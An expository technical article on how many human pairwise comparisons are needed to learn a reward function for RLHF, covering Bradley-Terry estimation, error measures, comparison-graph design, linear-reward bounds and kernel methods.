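# How many human preferences it takes to learn a reward function: sample complexity and kernel methods

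## Reward learning from comparisons and how sample size is measured

Reward learning means estimating a reward function from human judgements. A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to a response y to a prompt x, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers of language models learn this function from judgements because nobody can write a formula for "helpful", but most people can pick which of two answers they prefer. The estimated function then replaces the human judge during training. How accurate it is, and how many judgements that accuracy requires, are statistical questions.

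The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages after some preparation. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard pipeline. Developers start from a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and human labellers mark the better one. In the first stage the developers fit a reward function to these choices. It is usually a neural network, often the same language model with one extra linear layer that outputs a single number. In the second stage they train the language model, now called the policy, to maximize

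E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r̂ is the learned reward, π is the policy and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy near the sort of answers on which the reward estimate is accurate.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to skip the separate reward model by fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. This removes a training stage, but the method still estimates a reward from a finite number of comparisons. Researchers also still use separate reward models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), for example, trained language models against 13 of them in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*.

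### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To get from choices to rewards one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, on which y beats y' with probability

P(y beats y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two answers with equal reward split the labellers evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better answer 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. If y⁺ is the winner and y⁻ the loser in each of n comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the function r that minimizes the log-likelihood loss

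L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

The loss is small when the fitted reward puts winners well above losers, and large when it puts losers well above winners. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that minimizing the expected loss brings the model's choice probabilities as close as possible to the true ones in KL divergence, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often they appear in the data. This gives the fit a definite target even where human choices violate the Bradley-Terry model, though not on pairs that nobody compares.

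### What comparisons leave undetermined

Add to the reward any function f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The reward difference becomes

[r(x, y) + f(x)] − [r(x, y') + f(x)] = r(x, y) − r(x, y'),

and every choice probability stays where it was. The two rewards give any dataset exactly the same likelihood, so a billion labels could not separate them. Labellers who compare answers within a prompt can establish which tax advice is better and which recipe is better. They can't establish whether the tax advice scores higher than the recipe.

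This does no harm when training a policy. Rafailov and colleagues write the policy that maximizes the objective above as π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding f(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which cancels. Researchers therefore fix the shift by convention, for instance by requiring the rewards to average zero, and measure errors in reward differences. Theorems about numerical scores, where each label is the reward plus noise, need care when applied to comparisons, partly because scores reveal the level of the reward and comparisons do not.

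The noise in human choices makes it possible to infer the size of a difference in reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable given unlimited data of various types. If labellers always picked the better option, their choices would reveal only the order of the options, but if they err as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the frequency of error also reveals the size of the gap. A 60/40 split, for example, means a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) list other functions that theorists use in place of σ. With one of these, the linear function ½(1 + t), the same split means a gap of 0.2.

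### Sample complexity, worked on a single pair

Sample complexity is the number of labels needed to bring a given measure of error below a level ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A reported number of labels means little unless the error measure, ε and δ are all specified.

Suppose that 60% of labels favour answer A over answer B for a given prompt, and we want enough independent labels for the majority to favour A with at least 95% probability. The majority fails to favour A only if A's observed share, which averages 0.6, is 0.5 or lower. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of bounded random quantities falls far from its mean. Here, the probability of a shortfall of 0.1 or more is at most exp(−2n · 0.1²), where n is the number of labels. Setting this bound equal to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/0.02, so about 150 labels are enough.

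The figure of 150 labels is an upper bound on the number needed. A direct calculation with the binomial distribution shows that about 65 are enough, so Hoeffding's inequality overstates the need by a factor of more than two. A lower bound applies to every procedure, not only majority vote. Suppose the true split is either 60/40 or 40/60 and a procedure must be right 95% of the time in both cases. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which limits how well any test can distinguish two probability distributions, implies that the procedure needs at least 20 labels. The actual number, about 65, lies between the two bounds. Theorists often accept such a gap as long as both bounds grow at the same rate as the problem gets harder.

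The number of labels needed to identify the preferred option depends on how evenly the labels split and on the allowed error probability δ. If the split is ½ + m to ½ − m, then by Hoeffding's bound ln(1/δ)/(2m²) labels are enough, and the lower bound also grows as 1/m² when m is small. At δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound gives about 10 labels for a 90/10 preference and about 15,000 for a 51/49 preference.

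For a whole class of possible rewards, the corresponding benchmark is the minimax rate. Each estimator has a worst-case error over the class, and the minimax rate is how quickly the smallest of these worst-case errors shrinks with n. An upper bound for one estimator establishes the rate if it matches a lower bound for all estimators. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves matching bounds of order √(d/n) for rewards that are linear in d features, given data that represent the best responses well enough. Halving the error takes four times as many labels if it shrinks as n^(−1/2), and sixteen times as many if it shrinks as n^(−1/4).

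### Four measures of error

D denotes the true reward difference between two answers to a prompt, and D̂ denotes the learned one. Four measures of the error in D̂ are in common use.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Squared error of reward differences | Average of (D̂ − D)² over pairs drawn in the same way as the data |
| Worst-case error | Largest absolute value of D̂ − D over all prompts and pairs |
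| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Fraction of pairs on which D̂ and D have the same sign |
| Regret | True reward of the best response minus true reward of the response the policy picks, averaged over prompts |

Even for the single pair, these goals require different numbers of labels. By Hoeffding's bound, ranking A above B took 150 labels, while estimating the size of the gap to within roughly 0.2 takes about 740, because the 60% preference rate must be known to within five percentage points. A pair that is hard to rank can also add little regret. The 51/49 pair needs 15,000 labels to rank, but ranking it wrongly loses only 0.04 of reward.

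Worst-case error is the most demanding of the four measures in that a small worst-case error guarantees a small squared error and a small regret. Suppose no learned reward difference is off by more than ε, and the policy picks the answer with the highest learned reward. That answer's learned reward is at least as high as that of the truly best answer, so its true reward is at most ε lower. A small squared error or a small regret does not guarantee a small worst-case error. An error of 3 on one pair in 10,000 adds just 0.0009 to the average squared error, but a policy optimized for high learned reward may well choose the answer whose reward the error inflates.

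Zhu and colleagues proved that this worry applies to pairwise preferences. They show that the maximum-likelihood estimate's root-mean-square error in reward differences, measured on the compared pairs, shrinks as √(d/n). Yet they also construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, so more labels from the same source cannot bring it below that level. The cause is poor coverage, meaning that the comparisons hardly represent some actions. A policy that penalizes these actions has a regret that shrinks as 1/√n.

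A small simulation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the same pattern. A tiny neural reward model ranked the initial policy's actions accurately. The model's accuracy fell quickly as training shifted the policy toward other actions, and the true reward rose at first and then dropped.

Developers of reward models mostly report the share of pairs ranked correctly, which is only loosely tied to the other three measures. A learned reward ten times the true one ranks every pair correctly but has a large squared error. If the true gaps are all 0.01 and the learned reward reverses them, it ranks every pair wrong with a squared error of only 0.0004.

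If the learned reward orders all the answers to a prompt correctly, picking the top answer incurs no regret. But RLHF adjusts a policy by gradient steps, for a limited time and under a KL penalty, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards also matter. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow whenever the learned reward varies little across the answers the policy is likely to give. In a simplified setting with one adjustable number per response, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly.

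That construction is extreme, but measurements on language models also show a weak link. Shang and colleagues trained four models of one to three billion parameters against their 13 reward models and compared each reward model's ranking accuracy with the resulting gain in true reward. The rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The true reward came from a further reward model, so the preferences were simulated rather than human. Shang and colleagues also define "regret" differently from Zhu and colleagues, as the percentage of the achievable gain that a developer forgoes by choosing the most accurate reward model.

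So a theorem that squared error falls as 1/n bounds the error on the compared pairs, but doesn't by itself bound the policy's performance. Some of the apparent disagreement between papers is only notation, since a squared error of order 1/n and a root-mean-square error of order 1/√n are the same result. The other differences are real, and converting between those measures requires an extra assumption, usually about coverage or about how many pairs are close to ties.

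### From one pair to unlimited prompts

At 150 labels per pair, a million unrelated pairs would require 150 million labels, and a chatbot will also receive prompts that appear in no dataset. How can anyone learn a reward function that covers all these prompts?

The Bradley-Terry model alone lets labels on some pairs of answers predict preferences on others, but only within a prompt. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two reward gaps add up to 0.81, so A should beat C about 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. For a prompt with no labels, reversing the sign of the reward on every answer reverses their ranking but doesn't change the likelihood of the data. The worst-case sample complexity is therefore infinite unless a further assumption about the structure of the reward makes labels on one prompt informative about others.

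The simplest such assumption is the linear one that Zhu and colleagues use. Each response has a list of d known features φ(x, y), for example the activations of a pretrained language model just before its last layer, and the reward is a weighted sum ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ with unknown weights θ. A label on one pair gives evidence about θ in the direction φ(x, y) − φ(x, y'), and so about every other pair, on any prompt, whose feature difference has a component in that direction. The bound therefore depends on d instead of the number of prompts.

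This is parametric estimation, in which the unknowns are a fixed, finite list of numbers. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of those features, some error remains however many labels are collected. Nonparametric estimation allows the reward to be any function in an infinite-dimensional class and restricts it less strictly, say by requiring that similar responses have similar rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one version, which places a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions, on the reward. Kernel spaces make the same idea of similarity precise without a prior. The looser restriction usually requires more labels, since the error tends to shrink more slowly than n^(−1/2), at a rate that depends on how rough the class allows the reward to be. Neural reward models fit neither description well. They have a finite number of parameters, but often far more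 parameters than labels, and an error bound of √(d/n) is too large to be useful when d is in the billions.

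## Finite lists of items and linear rewards

The simplest reward to estimate is a list of d unrelated numbers, one for each of d answers to a single prompt. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, found how quickly the error in estimating such a list can shrink as the number of comparisons n grows. They fix the sum of the rewards at zero and assume that no reward exceeds a known bound B in absolute value. They also assume that labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or a related model.

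### The comparison graph

The comparison graph has a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that labellers compare. If the graph is in two separate pieces, the data can't determine the difference in reward between an answer in one piece and an answer in the other, just as they can't for answers to different prompts. If the graph is connected, the data can determine these differences, but some connected graphs require far more labels than others.

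To measure this, let zᵢ be the vector for comparison i that has 1 in the position of one answer, −1 in the position of the other and 0 elsewhere. The matrix

S = (1/n) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ

is the graph's Laplacian, with each line weighted by its share of the labels. If v lists the errors in the d estimated rewards, then vᵀSv is the average squared error in reward differences over the compared pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of S is always zero, because shifting every reward equally changes no difference. The next smallest, λ₂, is near zero when errors can build up across the graph while staying small between neighbours.

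Shah and colleagues proved two results for pairwise comparisons, given enough labels:

- Averaged over the compared pairs, the squared error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is of order d/n on any connected graph, and no estimator improves on this by more than a constant factor.
- Summed over the d rewards, its squared error is at most of order d/(λ₂n). On every graph, the worst-case sum is at least of order d²/n for any estimator.

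The constants depend on B. The eigenvalues of S add up to 2, so λ₂ is at most 2/(d − 1), and comparing all pairs equally often reaches that maximum. The total squared error is then of order d²/n, or d/n per answer. The number of labels needed for a fixed accuracy per answer therefore grows in proportion to d, although the number of pairs grows as d².

### A complete graph against a chain

In an example with 100 equally good answers and 99,000 labels, the m labels that directly compare two answers estimate the gap between their rewards with a variance of about 4/m. Indirect comparisons through other answers can be included by modelling each label as a wire with a resistance of 4 between the two answers it compares. The variance of the estimated gap between any two answers is then the effective resistance between them. Resistances add along a route, and extra routes lower the total.

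If labellers compare each answer only with the next in a chain, each of the 99 links gets 1,000 labels, and the estimate of its reward gap has a variance of 0.004. The estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of these 99 estimates, so its variance is about 0.4. If labellers compare all 4,950 pairs, each pair gets only 20 labels, but 98 two-step routes through other answers add evidence about the same gap, which reduces the variance to 0.004 for every pair.

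| Design for 100 answers | Labels per compared pair | Standard error for the least certain pair | Total squared error (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 20 | 0.06 | d²/n |
| Every answer against one reference answer | 1,000 | 0.09 | d²/n |
| Two groups of 50, joined by one pair | 40 | 0.33 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |
| Chain | 1,000 | 0.63 | between d³/n and d⁴/n |

The standard errors are large-sample approximations, and the rates come from Shah and colleagues. The root-mean-square error over the compared pairs is 0.06 in all four designs, so a developer who checks the chain only on held-out labels for neighbouring answers would not notice a problem.

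The proofs leave a gap between d³/n and d⁴/n for the chain. Shah and colleagues proved that when each label is a noisy numerical score of the difference between two answers, the total squared error is of order tr(S†)/n, where tr(S†) is the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues of S. They conjectured the same for comparisons. The chain's error would then be of order d³/n, and by this measure a chain of 100 answers would need about 34 times as many labels as the complete graph. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) supports this conjecture. It proves that, with many labels per compared pair, the best achievable relative error from comparisons scales with the square root of the graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors.

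Shah and colleagues also tried five designs on paid online workers, who judged the areas of circles, people's ages and the distances between cities. The complete graph generally did best and the chain worst, but the designs did not always rank as the theory predicted. The researchers suggest that real choices may depart from the assumed model.

### What 2026 work added

Averages over answers can hide a few very bad estimates. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bounded the error for every pair at once. In the notation used here, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap between answers j and k is off by at most a constant times

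√(R_jk · log d) + (log d)²/(nλ₂),

with probability at least 1 − 1/d². R_jk is the effective resistance between the two answers when each label is a wire of resistance 1, and the constant depends on the range of the rewards. The bound requires nλ₂ to grow faster than (log d)².

Earlier bounds of this type required either that no answer appear in far more comparisons than another, or further conditions that are hard to check. Dropping these requirements matters because real datasets are often lopsided. Suppose each pair enters the dataset independently with probability at least p. The worst-case error then goes to zero if dp grows faster than (log d)², however much the probabilities vary above p. When every pair has the same probability, dp must be at least about log d for the graph to be connected.

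Han and colleagues show that something like the second term in the bound is a real source of error, not just a by-product of the proof. In their example, two answers have rewards log 2 and −log 2, and the other d − 2 answers have reward 0. Labellers compare each of the two with each of the others L times. The estimated reward gap between the two has random error of about 3/√((d − 2)L), plus a systematic overstatement of about 3/(4L). Adding more answers with reward 0 reduces only the random error. With L = 100 and d = 10,000, the random error is 0.003 and the overstatement is 0.0075.

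For poorly connected graphs, the bound is too loose to be useful. In the chain of 100 answers above, the second term is about 21 before multiplying by any constant, while the actual standard error is at most 0.63. Even on well-connected random graphs, the error for the worst pair shrinks slowly. In simulations by Han and colleagues with rewards drawn between −1.5 and 1.5, the largest error averaged 4.08 for 2,048 items with about 34 comparisons each, and 2.31 for 16,384 items with about 96 comparisons each.

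All these results use the Bradley-Terry formula, or a similar one, to add up gaps along a route. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies weaker models that assume an underlying order but no such formula. For a long chain, its lower bound implies an average squared error in the choice probabilities of about 1/16 in the worst case, even with unlimited labels on every link. Alternate answers in the chain (the first, third, fifth and so on) are never compared directly with each other, and without a formula for adding gaps the data may not determine their order. Randomly assigning the answers to places in the graph makes accurate estimation possible for many graphs, though only on average over the assignments.

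### Comparisons and numerical scores

Shah and colleagues proved that having labellers score answers from 0 to 100, instead of choosing between two, changes the error only by a constant factor, even though a score seems to contain more information. If labellers score each answer equally often with Gaussian noise, the total squared error is of order d²/n, as it is for comparisons spread over all pairs. Which format needs fewer labels therefore depends on how noisy people's judgments are in each.

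They measured this on seven tasks with 100 workers per task, half of whom, on average, gave scores while the rest made comparisons. They turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items got the higher score. For the two tasks with no correct answers, they counted disagreement among workers as error. In six of the seven tasks, converted scores had a higher error rate than direct comparisons. When workers judged the areas of circles, the error rate was 17% for converted scores and 6% for direct comparisons. Scoring also took longer than comparing in all seven tasks.

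### The bound for linear rewards

A list of d separate rewards is a special case of the linear reward r(x, y) = ⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩, in which answer j has a feature vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues extended the first of Shah and colleagues' results to arbitrary known features. Now zᵢ is the feature difference φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′), and S = (1/n) Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ is the covariance matrix of these differences, without subtracting their mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂ satisfies

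‖θ̂ − θ‖_S ≤ (C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n), where ‖v‖_S = √(vᵀSv).

C is a universal constant, and γ is the smallest value of σ′, the slope of the logistic function, over the reward gaps that the model allows. The left side is the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the compared pairs. This version assumes that S is invertible. When it isn't, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix to S, which introduces an extra term in the bound.

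The proof uses the slope and curvature of the loss. At the true θ, the loss should be nearly flat, because θ minimizes the expected loss. Away from θ, the loss must curve upward. If the slope at θ is small and the curvature is large, the minimum can't be far from θ.

**Gradient concentration.** Let cᵢ be 1 if the labeller picks yᵢ and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the log-likelihood loss L at the true weights is

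∇L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ (cᵢ − σ(⟨θ, zᵢ⟩)) zᵢ.

Each bracket is a label minus its own probability, so it averages zero and has variance at most 1/4. The terms are independent and mostly cancel. To see how much is left, measure the gradient's squared length as gᵀS⁻¹g. Its expected value is at most

(1/(4n²)) Σ zᵢᵀS⁻¹zᵢ = d/(4n),

because the sum equals n times the trace of S⁻¹S, which is nd. This is where the dimension enters the bound. A concentration inequality for such quadratic expressions then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared length is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n.

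**Strong convexity.** The matrix of second derivatives of the loss is (1/n) Σ σ′(⟨θ, zᵢ⟩) zᵢzᵢᵀ. Since σ′ is at least γ, the loss curves upward at least as fast as γS in every direction. Writing Δ = θ̂ − θ, this gives

L(θ̂) ≥ L(θ) + ⟨∇L(θ), Δ⟩ + (γ/2)‖Δ‖_S².

Since θ̂ minimizes the loss, L(θ̂) ≤ L(θ). Hence (γ/2)‖Δ‖_S² is at most −⟨∇L(θ), Δ⟩, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is at most ‖Δ‖_S times the length of the gradient. Dividing by (γ/2)‖Δ‖_S shows that the error ‖Δ‖_S is at most 2/γ times the gradient's length, and the bound follows.

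The same inequality applies to a pair of answers that nobody compares. If the pair's features differ by z, the error in its reward gap is at most ‖Δ‖_S · √(zᵀS⁻¹z). The second factor is large when the data contain few differences in the direction of z. For a plain list of answers, zᵀS⁻¹z (with the pseudoinverse in place of S⁻¹) is n times the effective resistance between the two answers, so a long distance between answers along a chain of comparisons is the same problem as poor coverage in a feature space. This problem is also the reason for the penalty in Zhu and colleagues' cautious policy.

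### The curvature factor

The bound contains 1/γ, the curvature factor. For a reward gap t,

1/σ′(t) = 2 + e^t + e^(−t).

| Reward gap | Share choosing the better answer | 1/σ′ | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 22 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 15,000 |

The last column applies the large-sample formula to a single pair. Out of a thousand labels, about seven favor the worse answer at a reward gap of 5, and two or three do at a gap of 6, so telling the two gaps apart depends on a handful of labels. Ranking such a pair is easy because nearly everyone agrees, but the factor increases the number of labels needed to learn how much better one answer is.

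This difficulty does not arise for numerical scores with a fixed amount of noise, where a gap of 5 is as easy to measure as a gap of 0. For comparisons it is unavoidable. Shah and colleagues proved that the minimax error grows without limit as the allowed range B of the rewards grows.

Still, the bound of Zhu and colleagues exaggerates the damage in two ways. It takes γ at the largest gap the model allows, even if hardly any pair has such a gap. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ has length at most 5, gaps of up to 10 are possible, and the factor is about 22,000. (The printed lemma uses half the largest gap in its formula for γ, but the proof needs the full gap.)

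The proof also counts the factor γ twice, because it bounds the variance of each label by 1/4 when that variance is actually σ′. Labels on lopsided pairs therefore carry little information but also little noise. Standard large-sample theory takes this into account and gives an average squared error of at most d/(γn), compared with d/(γ²n) in the proof. With 4,096 features, a target root-mean-square error of 0.1 and gaps of up to 1, the proof requires about 11 million labels and the large-sample formula at most 2.1 million. With gaps of up to 5, the figures are 9 billion and 62 million. The rate is √(d/n) in each case, but the constant in the proof is not a useful basis for estimating how many labels to collect.

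### Ranking several answers at once

Labellers can also rank K answers to a prompt. The usual model is Plackett-Luce, in which the labeller picks one answer as the best, each with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's reward. The labeller then picks the best of those left in the same way, and so on. With K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

One way to fit a reward to rankings is to maximize the Plackett-Luce likelihood. The other is to split each ranking of K items into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF. Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods have errors of order √(d/n) for fixed K, where n now counts rankings. Their bound for the full likelihood has an additional factor of K², which they attribute to a loose proof. In the large-sample limit, the full-likelihood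 estimate has the smaller variance. It was also more accurate in their simulations with three features, by a wider margin for K = 9 than for K = 4.

Splitting loses information because the pairs from one ranking are not independent. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A above C follows, and the split method counts it as fresh evidence. The loss is modest. When all the answers have equal rewards, one can work out the large-sample variances by hand:

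| Label | Worth in independent comparisons, K = 4 | Worth in independent comparisons, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick of the best answer only | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Full ranking, split into pairs | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Full ranking, full likelihood | 3.8 | 12.3 |

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs but is worth only about 12 independent comparisons. Picking only the best answer is never worth more than two comparisons, however long the list. This fits Shah and colleagues' proof that asking for the best of m answers changes the constants but not the rate. These figures depend on people ranking nine answers as carefully as they compare two. Both groups of researchers cite psychological work that recommends no more than seven options.

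### When the features are wrong

Suppose the only feature is length, coded as 1 for a short answer, 2 for a medium one and 3 for a long one, and people prefer the medium answer. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, which no weight on length can reproduce. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the estimated weight tends to zero as the number of labels grows. All three answers then get nearly the same fitted reward, so the fitted difference in reward is off by about 1 for two of the three pairs, and collecting more labels doesn't fix this.

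If labellers compare only the short and medium answers, the weight tends to 1. This fits the compared pair exactly, but it rates the long answer above the medium one by 1, when the medium answer is actually better by 1. The choice of pairs affects how fast the estimate converges and, if the features are wrong, also what it converges to. This error can remain even when the dataset is large and the standard error is small.

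In practice, developers usually train the features along with the final weights, as Zhu and colleagues note of InstructGPT. Their extension to rewards nonlinear in θ has an error term that does not shrink as n grows. This term is proportional to how sharply the reward's gradient changes with θ, so it is zero for linear rewards. It may be due more to the proof than to the estimator, and they leave open whether it can be removed.

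The other remedy is to add features. In the example, including the square of length fixes the fit and adds one weight. But adding every square and pairwise product of 1,000 features gives about 500,000 weights, and at a fixed curvature factor, the number of labels given by the bound rises by a factor of about 500.

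## Estimating a reward function in a kernel space

One can fit a reward on every square and pairwise product of 1,000 features without listing the 500,000 weights. Let φ(a) be the vector of the original 1,000 features for a, a prompt and its answer. With suitable scaling, the inner product of the enlarged feature vectors for a and b is (1 + ⟨φ(a), φ(b)⟩)², which takes about 1,000 multiplications to compute. An estimator that needs only inner products can use this formula, and other formulas give the inner product for infinitely many features.

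A kernel is a symmetric function k(a, b) for which the sum Σ wᵢwⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) is never negative, whatever the answers aᵢ and weights wᵢ. Every kernel is the inner product of some list of features, finite or infinite, computed for a and for b. In practice, it measures how similar two answers are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(u − v)²/2), for points u and v on a line, equals 1 when the points coincide, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

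### The kernel space and its norm

For a fixed answer c, k(·, c) is a function of the other answer. With the Gaussian kernel it is a hill centred on c. The kernel space, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), consists of all weighted sums of such functions,

r = Σ wⱼ k(·, cⱼ),

together with the limits of such sums. The rule ⟨k(·, a), k(·, b)⟩ = k(a, b) defines its inner product. Applying the rule to r gives

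⟨r, k(·, a)⟩ = Σ wⱼ k(cⱼ, a) = r(a).

The reproducing property means that evaluating a reward at an answer is the same as taking the reward's inner product with that answer's kernel function. Each kernel has exactly one space with this property, by a theorem of Moore and Aronszajn that *Constructing Gaussian Processes via Samplets* (2024) reviews.

The squared norm is ‖r‖² = ⟨r, r⟩ = Σ wᵢwⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ). It measures roughness because it limits how much the reward can change between similar answers. By the reproducing property and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

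|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ‖r‖ · √(k(a, a) − 2k(a, b) + k(b, b)).

With the Gaussian kernel, the square root is 0.89 for the points 0 and 1, and 0.10 for the points 0 and 0.1, so a reward that changes by 1 between 0 and 0.1 must have a norm of at least 10.

Some functions are too rough to belong to the space. Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, worked out which bell-shaped bumps the Gaussian kernel's space contains. For the kernel above, the bump exp(−t²/(2w²)) belongs only if its width w exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.707. Its norm is 1 at width 1 and 2.4 at width 0.71. The norm measures roughness only approximately, because very wide bumps also have large norms (2.7 at width 10). These bumps approach a constant, and the space contains no constant function except zero.

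A reward function outside the space can often be approximated by one inside it. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* that the spaces of common kernels can approximate almost any continuous function on a bounded region. A closer approximation requires a larger norm.

The eigenfunction expansion gives a second view of the norm. Under mild conditions,

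k(a, b) = Σ μₘ eₘ(a) eₘ(b),

where the eigenvalues μₘ are positive and shrink towards zero. The eigenfunctions eₘ have an average square of 1 over the answers and are orthogonal to one another. A reward r = Σ cₘeₘ then has squared norm Σ cₘ²/μₘ. A component with coefficient 1 adds 1 to the squared norm if its eigenvalue is 1, and 1,000 if its eigenvalue is 0.001. For smooth kernels, the eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues are the ones that oscillate quickly. How fast the eigenvalues shrink determines how fast the estimate can converge.

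### The difference kernel

Labellers' choices depend only on reward gaps, and the reproducing property turns a gap into a single inner product:

r(a) − r(b) = ⟨r, k(·, a) − k(·, b)⟩.

The function k(·, a) − k(·, b) thus takes the place of the feature difference in a linear model. The inner product of two such functions, one for the pair (a, b) and one for the pair (c, d), is

k_D((a, b), (c, d)) = k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d).

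This is the difference kernel. It is large when a resembles c and b resembles d, so a preference for a over b is evidence for c over d. Swapping a and b reverses its sign. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause (2024) call it the dueling kernel in *Bandits with Preference Feedback*. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) builds the same kernel from a neural network's features.

The difference kernel also guarantees that the gap from a to c equals the gap from a to b plus the gap from b to c. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) simulates a person choosing between combinations of temperature and humidity, and fits three models to 130 comparisons. The model with the difference kernel predicted 95% of new comparisons correctly. A standard classifier that took the two options as one long input was correct on 86%, and a small neural network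 on 85%. When two training comparisons implied a third, the model with the difference kernel always predicted the third correctly, while the other two did so 94% of the time. The simulated choices came from a single reward function, so the difference kernel's assumption was true by construction.

If people really prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward function can reproduce their choices. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a kernel for that case, k(a, c)k(b, d) − k(a, d)k(b, c). It still changes sign when a and b are swapped, but it allows cycles. They recommend modelling the causes of apparent inconsistency, such as noise or conflicting criteria, before giving up on a reward function.

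Pásztor and colleagues proved that if every eigenfunction averages zero, the gap function has the same norm in the difference kernel's space as the reward has in the original space. This lets theorems about logistic regression on single items carry over to pairs. They add that common kernels meet the condition automatically on symmetric domains, but the Gaussian kernel on an interval does not, since its leading eigenfunction is positive everywhere. The norms are still equal in that case, because equality requires only that the space contain no nonzero function that can be added to the reward without changing any gap. When any two items can be compared, only constant functions have that property, and the Gaussian kernel's space contains no nonzero constants. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) shows that the spaces of many other smooth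 kernels also exclude them.

### Kernel logistic regression and the representer theorem

Let aᵢ be the winner and bᵢ the loser of comparison i. Penalized kernel logistic regression picks the reward in the kernel space that minimizes

Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(aᵢ) − r(bᵢ)])) + (λ/2)‖r‖².

The sum is the Bradley-Terry loss without the earlier division by n, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a best fit may not exist without it. With a single comparison, for example, a larger reward gap in favor of the preferred option always lowers the loss.

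The minimization runs over an infinite-dimensional space, but the representer theorem reduces it to n numbers. Write gᵢ = k(·, aᵢ) − k(·, bᵢ), and split any candidate reward into a weighted sum of the gᵢ and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The fitted gap in comparison i is ⟨r, gᵢ⟩, which the remainder doesn't affect. The remainder does add to the norm. The best reward therefore has no remainder, and

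r̂ = Σ αᵢ [k(·, aᵢ) − k(·, bᵢ)].

The fitted reward is a weighted sum of kernel differences, one per comparison. If K is the n × n matrix of difference-kernel values between comparisons, the fitted gaps are the entries of Kα and the squared norm is αᵀKα. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

αᵢ = σ(−D̂ᵢ)/λ,

where D̂ᵢ is the fitted gap in comparison i. Each weight is the fitted probability of the opposite choice, divided by λ. A comparison that the rest of the data already predict gets a weight near zero, and no comparison can get a weight above 1/λ, so a single mistaken label has limited influence.

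*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) applies the same likelihood to reward gaps in function classes that need not form a kernel space. The representer theorem is not available for such classes, so the fit no longer reduces to one weight per comparison.

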